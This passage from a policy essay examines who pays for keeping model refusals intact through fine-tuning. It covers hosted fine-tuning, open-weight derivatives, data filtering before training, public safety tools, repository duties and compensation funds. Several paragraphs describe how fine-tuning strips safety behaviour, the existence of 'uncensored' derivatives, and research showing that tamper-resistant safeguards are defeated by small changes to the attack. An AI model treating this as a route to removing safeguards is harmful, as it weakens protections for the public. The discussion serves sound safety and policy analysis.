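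OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. A clinic firm that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would have to put its instructions and sample replies into Luna's prompt, then test the result. OpenAI advises customers to compare the two models' answers, speed and cost, but its migration advice doesn't mention refusals. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026, six weeks before the models, and referred customers to Promptfoo.

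Forced migration might make the clinic's assistant safer, because the firm would get Luna's safety behaviour as the developer trained it. But some customers say that prompts can't replace what they built. One customer in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters and finds that prompts and retrieval don't produce a consistent personality. If customers like this one download an open-weight model instead, their models will no longer go through the host's safety test.

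### What other hosts offer

Microsoft's cloud service still offers fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and a few open-weight models, such as Llama-3.3-70B. Customers can use a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for a year after training ends, and can train new versions until Microsoft retires the base model, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog. An OpenAI customer could therefore upload the same data to Microsoft and train again.

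The offer for GPT-4o was less useful to people leaving OpenAI, because Microsoft extended its training period only for organizations that had become fine-tuning customers by 31 March 2026. OpenAI announced its withdrawal five weeks after that date.

Microsoft is more selective about who can customize stronger models. In May 2026, it made reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, generally available for GPT-5, but only to customers it approves (Microsoft, 2026). In June, it offered a service called Frontier Tuning in private preview through its own engineers, with early customers that included EY and Bristol Myers Squibb. A small clinic software firm is unlikely to get that help from Microsoft's engineers.

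Sawers reports that Google offers business customers managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Specialists such as Together AI are an option mainly for companies that want to fine-tune an open-weight model without renting and managing the processors themselves.

These services make OpenAI's withdrawal less damaging, but moving between them isn't simple. Microsoft lets customers copy a fine-tuned model between regions and subscriptions, but only within the same organization. A firm that leaves can take its training data and test questions, but has to pay again for training, testing and review.

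### Should the law require hosting?

A government could go further and allow companies to customize the most capable models only through a host. The developer or a licensed cloud company would keep the weights, train the model on the customer's data and test the result before release. Williams and colleagues recommend making developers account for likely modifications, and this is one way to do it, though there seems to be no detailed legislative proposal for it yet.

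The rule would change little for many of the strongest models, because their developers don't release the weights. It would matter for the most capable open-weight models, and perhaps for a new Microsoft product. Microsoft's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* advertises "MAI Licensed Weights", which are based on the company's own models and available at first to selected customers. If those customers will hold the weights, the rule could prohibit the arrangement.

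#### Responsibility and cheaper tests

Hosting would make responsibility clearer, because the host controls the training, and a large host can pay damages that would bankrupt the clinic firm. But to keep the host responsible, the rule would need to limit contract clauses that make customers reimburse the host.

Testing would also cost less per model. A host with 1,000 medical customers could spend $100,000 a year on medical questions and expert grading, which is $100 per customer. A regulator could also inspect a handful of hosts thoroughly instead of sampling thousands of small firms.

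#### Market power and lock-in

The main drawback is that the rule would give hosts more bargaining power. A customizer that dislikes a host's prices can now threaten to download a strong open-weight model instead. If the law removed that option, hosts could charge more.

In the game by Laufer and colleagues, hosting could reduce total safety if it gave the developer a larger share of the revenue. Suppose safety work costs the customizer half as much as it costs the developer, and the two split the revenue equally. The developer then provides 0.25 of safety and the customizer 0.50, for a total of 0.75. If a hosting rule let the developer take 80% of the revenue, the developer would provide 0.40, but the customizer would provide only 0.20, and the total would fall to 0.60. If their costs were equal, the total would stay the same. So a more powerful host endangers safety mainly when safety work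 costs the customizer less than the developer, as it probably does for medical questions.

OpenAI's withdrawal shows the risk of depending on one host. Its customers can still retrain GPT-4.1 at Microsoft, but if the law required hosting and a model had only one host, a customer would lose its product if that host withdrew.

A hosting rule could reduce this risk by requiring developers of the strongest models to license at least two competing hosts. It could also require a year's notice before shutting down a fine-tuned model. If a customer fine-tuned with LoRA, the host could transfer the customer's add-on to a competitor that runs the same base model. Developers might object that add-ons reveal something about their models' internal structure, but a transfer between licensed hosts reveals less than a public download of the weights.

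#### Private data

Hosted fine-tuning also means giving another company the training data, which for the clinic is patients' messages. Microsoft says it doesn't use customer data to train shared models and doesn't share customers' content with model providers. That may satisfy many clinics, but some hospitals and government agencies can't let such data leave their own systems, so a hosting rule would prevent them from customizing the strongest models.

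Keeping data in one place also costs more. Microsoft's standard training tier guarantees that data stays in the customer's region. The cheaper global tier copies the data and weights to wherever training runs, and the developer tier, which uses idle machines, doesn't guarantee a location. If the law made hosting compulsory, it could reasonably require hosts to offer regional storage at close to cost.

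#### Customers who leave

A hosting rule could also drive customers away from hosts. If it covers only the strongest models, a firm that finds hosting too expensive or the host's blocks too arbitrary can download a weaker open-weight model and fine-tune it with no safety test. The clinic firm could do this easily because it needs only an 8-billion-parameter model. A rule that also covered small models would be nearly impossible to enforce, since copies of their weights are already on many people's computers.

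A better first step would be to regulate hosts that already offer fine-tuning, without forbidding other routes. Regulators could require these hosts to compare each customized model with its original, add safety examples on request, and publish how often customers successfully dispute a block. A customer that disputed a block could see the failed answers and get a decision within a few days. The clinic firm would then have a better reason to stay with a host than a legal ban on leaving, and the host would spend little compared with what delays now cost its customers.

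## Who pays when the weights are open and the customizer cannot be charged?

If the clinic software firm leaves its host and downloads an open-weight model, it usually pays the developer nothing. The contract clause proposed earlier rewarded safety testing with a $15,000 discount, but a developer can't discount a free model. The developer also never sees the customized version, so it can't test that version, block its release or watch for dangerous requests. It can't recall the model either, and Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, points out that a developer effectively can't shut down what others have built with its released weights.

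A licence can attach conditions to a free model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Meta restricts how people may use Llama, which is one reason to call it open-weight and not open source. But usually only the owner of the rights can enforce such conditions, and Partnership on AI suggests that enforcement may need new sources of money. Conditions also get lost. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences drifted from restrictive to permissive as people built one model on another, and that model cards got shorter. A requirement to test for lost refusals could disappear in the same way.

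### How much customization uses open weights

In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, many of them derived from a few model families. According to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research, people had published 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's by the end of July, and were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. The Qwen total has since passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000, perhaps because it also counts derivatives on other sites.

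These totals are a poor measure of fine-tuning. They include quantized models, which are compressed copies that need less memory, and leave out models that companies keep private, as the clinic firm would. Most published models also have hardly any users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, another Chinese report on Hugging Face's figures, puts the share with fewer than 200 downloads at 85.6%.

Probably more than half of customization uses open weights, though nobody seems to have measured the share. The research company Forrester describes fine-tuned models as mostly open-weight models with further training. *DP-SelFT* (2026) gives two reasons: companies that sell fine-tuning usually offer it for only some of their models, and customers with confidential data often can't send it to those companies. OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning should increase the share. In Mozilla's *The State of Open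 Source AI* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the question covered any kind of use, not just customization.

### Customizers nobody can bill

The clinic firm is easy to find and has $1.5 million, so a court can make it pay something. Many customizers of open models are harder to reach. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those published by unaffiliated users received 33.8% of downloads, and those from international or online groups received another 23.8%. Some of these publishers only repackage models. But a victim may be unable to identify the person behind an account, and few individuals could pay $10 million even if identified. Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven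 new repositories on the site in September 2026, which adds another step to the search.

It may also be hard to collect from the developer. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face downloads. According to 华尔街见闻, even American companies built most of the very large open models they released in the first seven months of 2026 on Chinese ones. An American family that won a judgment against a Chinese developer might have to enforce it in China.

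Free weights also change the developer's incentives. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, a developer that receives none of the revenue provides no safety. If costs are equal, the customizer then provides all of the 0.50 that the two companies would otherwise have provided together. But a hobbyist who gives a model away has no buyers to pay for safety. Real developers provide more safety than the game predicts, partly because they often sell a hosted version of the same model.

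### Spending before release

A developer that can't supervise customizers can still make a model less dangerous before releasing its weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026, releasing the weights in November. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the model had become better at hacking as a side effect of its training, partly from security material in general data and partly from security exercises in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

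Moonshot then tested how often the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks, given three attempts at each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other open models on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
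| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. It probably had even less effect on what attackers can do, since they can download DeepSeek's model instead. When several developers give away capable models, one developer's restraint protects the public only if the others also show restraint.

Moonshot justified the release by arguing that its model was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old code. The second argument also suggests a drawback to stricter limits, because defenders would lose the same skill as attackers.

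Removing material from the pre-training data, before the model learns it, can work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models performed as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing bill. For the clinic firm's 8-billion-parameter model, 1% would be about $30,000 at the processor prices used earlier, and the developer would pay it once for all its customizers.

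Resistance to 300 million tokens of training is weaker protection than it sounds, because by the same arithmetic that much training costs an attacker about $50 in processor time, or perhaps a few thousand dollars if the estimate is far too low. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text is harder. Filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with a search tool does not need to train the model.

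Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safety training harder to remove. Partnership on AI mentions "self-destructing" models, which would stop working if somebody tampered with their safeguards, but describes such research as early-stage. Some of these methods did well in their inventors' tests, but Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training data, could defeat them. A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker might still survive fine-tuning on a clinic's harmless messages. That would be enough for well-meaning customizers, and developers could test for it cheaply.

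Filtering the training data doesn't solve the clinic's problem, because a medical model has to know which doses are lethal, and writing a phishing email requires no special knowledge. Filtering therefore makes most sense for narrow subjects that almost no legitimate customizer needs, such as making biological weapons. Outsiders also struggle to check the filtering when developers don't disclose their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

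### Who would fund safety tools that everyone can copy?

Refusals could instead get help from safety data and tests that every customizer can use free of charge. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that such a good is worth providing when the benefits to all its users together exceed its cost:

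$$\sum_i b_i > C$$

where $b_i$ is the benefit to user $i$ and $C$ the cost. A private buyer, however, compares the cost only with its own benefit. Suppose a set of 20,000 safety examples for one popular model costs $100,000, and 5,000 customizers would each gain $50 from it. The set is worth $250,000, but no customizer would buy it alone. A seller could try charging each of them $20, until one of them posted a copy online.

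Public money is easiest to justify where a few purchases reach many users. Fine-tuning is concentrated on models from five developers (Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek), according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. If these companies released 30 widely used models in a year, a separate set of safety examples for each would cost $3 million. Each model needs its own set because examples that suit one model can make another more dangerous, as Fang and colleagues found with BeaverTails. Somebody would also have to update the sets. In Mozilla's survey, 24% of developers named maintenance and updates as a challenge with open models, and 18% named fine-tuning.

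Some shared safety work already has funding:

- The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which publishes free software for testing models.
- ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety tools for online platforms, started in 2025 with more than $27 million from Google, OpenAI and other donors.
- Meta gives away Llama Guard, a separate model that filters requests and answers. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't damage it, though the customizer pays to run it.
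- A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its data and training code as well as its weights, as Mozilla reports. Customizers of such a model don't face the usual problem of developers keeping their safety data private.

None of these seems to pay specifically for preserving refusals during fine-tuning. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test open models at public expense. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July and planned to release as open weights by 27 July. Forkast reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for American frontier models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks. Moonshot then released the weights as planned,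 under what *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls a restrictive licence. The test gave defenders useful information, but it examined the original model, and nobody has a budget for testing the versions that thousands of customizers make from it.

Free data also doesn't help a firm that doesn't know it needs it. In Tsoy's model, subsidies raise safety when they reach customizers that are still doing safety work, and a firm that has never tested refusals isn't doing any. The tools it already uses may be a better way to reach it. Unsloth, an account that publishes models ready for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives in the Hugging Face figures. If such suppliers mixed safety examples into training by default, the clinic firm would get them without thinking about refusals, and a toxicology company could turn that default off.

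With public funding, taxpayers would pay for part of the safety of commercial products, even those of companies that could easily afford it. A levy on large developers and cloud companies would avoid some of this, although free models bring their developers little revenue to tax.

### What repositories and cloud companies can do

Model repositories are few and easy to identify, so legislators might want to give them the duties that customizers escape. Partnership on AI suggests that repositories could handle complaints about models, check that documentation is complete, and suspend users who break the rules.

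Labelling is the cheapest duty. A repository could show whether a model has passed a regression test, which would help a clinic software firm choose a base model. But a warning can also attract people. In late October, Hugging Face listed 1.73 million downloads for one derivative of Qwen3.8-27B with "uncensored" in its name, and 7.52 million for the original. The derivative's users didn't lose refusals by accident, though some probably had good reasons for choosing it, such as research or fiction.

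Testing would cost less than the number of models suggests, because 1.5% of them receive 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. At the end of July, that 1.5% was about 44,000 models. The automated check of 135 requests described earlier costs less than $10, so checking each of them once would cost at most about $440,000, and less in practice because many aren't language models. Checking every model with at least 200 downloads would cost about $4.3 million. The owner could probably afford either, since Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion in August 2026, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*. But a $10 check finds only large losses of safety behaviour, and people who disliked the test could publish elsewhere.

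Removing an open model from a repository makes it harder to find, but anybody who has downloaded it can keep it or post a copy, so removal is less effective than it would be for a hosted model. Partnership on AI says repositories can control registered users who upload models much better than people who download them. Existing law gives repositories little reason to intervene. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts should act against illegal content once they know about it, but a model that refuses too few requests usually isn't illegal. Reviewing such models before publication would catch more of them, but Partnership on AI warns that it could slow developers who publish frequent revisions and make the repository a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

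Even a perfect repository would miss the clinic firm's model, because the firm downloads a properly tested original, trains it privately and never uploads the result. The firm's cloud company is better placed to notice a problem. If it provides the model as a managed service, it can test the model and filter dangerous requests, much as Microsoft does. If it only rents out processors, it normally doesn't know what they are running, and it would have to inspect a customer's private work to find out. A firm with its own graphics card doesn't need a cloud company.

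### What open weights are worth

One simple response is to ban companies from releasing strong models as open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. Open weights have large benefits, so a ban would have to prevent a lot of harm to be worthwhile. The easiest benefit to quantify is price competition. On a software engineering test reported by 凤凰网, the open model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average of $3.99 each, while the closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. A company with 10,000 such tasks a year would save about $94,000 by choosing GLM, more than twice the $40,000 that retention work costs in the running example.

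A ban would also hurt research. In the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. For example, outsiders could run most of the experiments on lost refusals only because they had the weights.

Fortune (2026) reports that businesses also choose open models to keep control of their data, including to be sure that a supplier won't use it to train a competing product. With a local copy, they also don't have to share private training data with a host or lose their product when the host retires the model. Some products would never interest a large supplier. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and an app that lets farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases on their phones without a signal.

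These benefits don't cancel the harm, because outsiders such as the poisoned relative don't receive them. But the benefits are a reason to prefer measures that leave the weights available, at least for models like the clinic's. The case for withholding weights is stronger when a model could help cause a catastrophe, because nobody could recall the weights afterwards and no customizer could pay for the damage.

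### The harms that remain unpaid

| Approach | Who pays | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Developer filters data before training | Developer, and users who needed the missing knowledge | Harm that needs only common knowledge, such as phishing, and harm from less careful developers' models |
| Developer makes refusals harder to remove | Developer | Deliberate removal, and accidental loss if the method fails |
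| Public or industry funds data and tests | Taxpayers, donors or companies that pay a levy | Customizers that don't use them |
| Repository labels, tests or removes models | Repository and its paying customers | Private models, and copies on other sites |
| Cloud company tests and filters | Cloud company and its customers | Rented processors it can't inspect, and models on people's own machines |

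These approaches all try to prevent harm, but none compensates a victim when the customizer is anonymous or bankrupt. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers and collects the money from insurers, so insured drivers ultimately pay. Large developers and cloud companies could finance a similar fund for AI. Careful companies would then pay for careless ones, and the fund would give an anonymous customizer no reason to preserve refusals. A victim would also have to show that a model contributed to the injury, which may be impossible if the attacker ran it on their own laptop.
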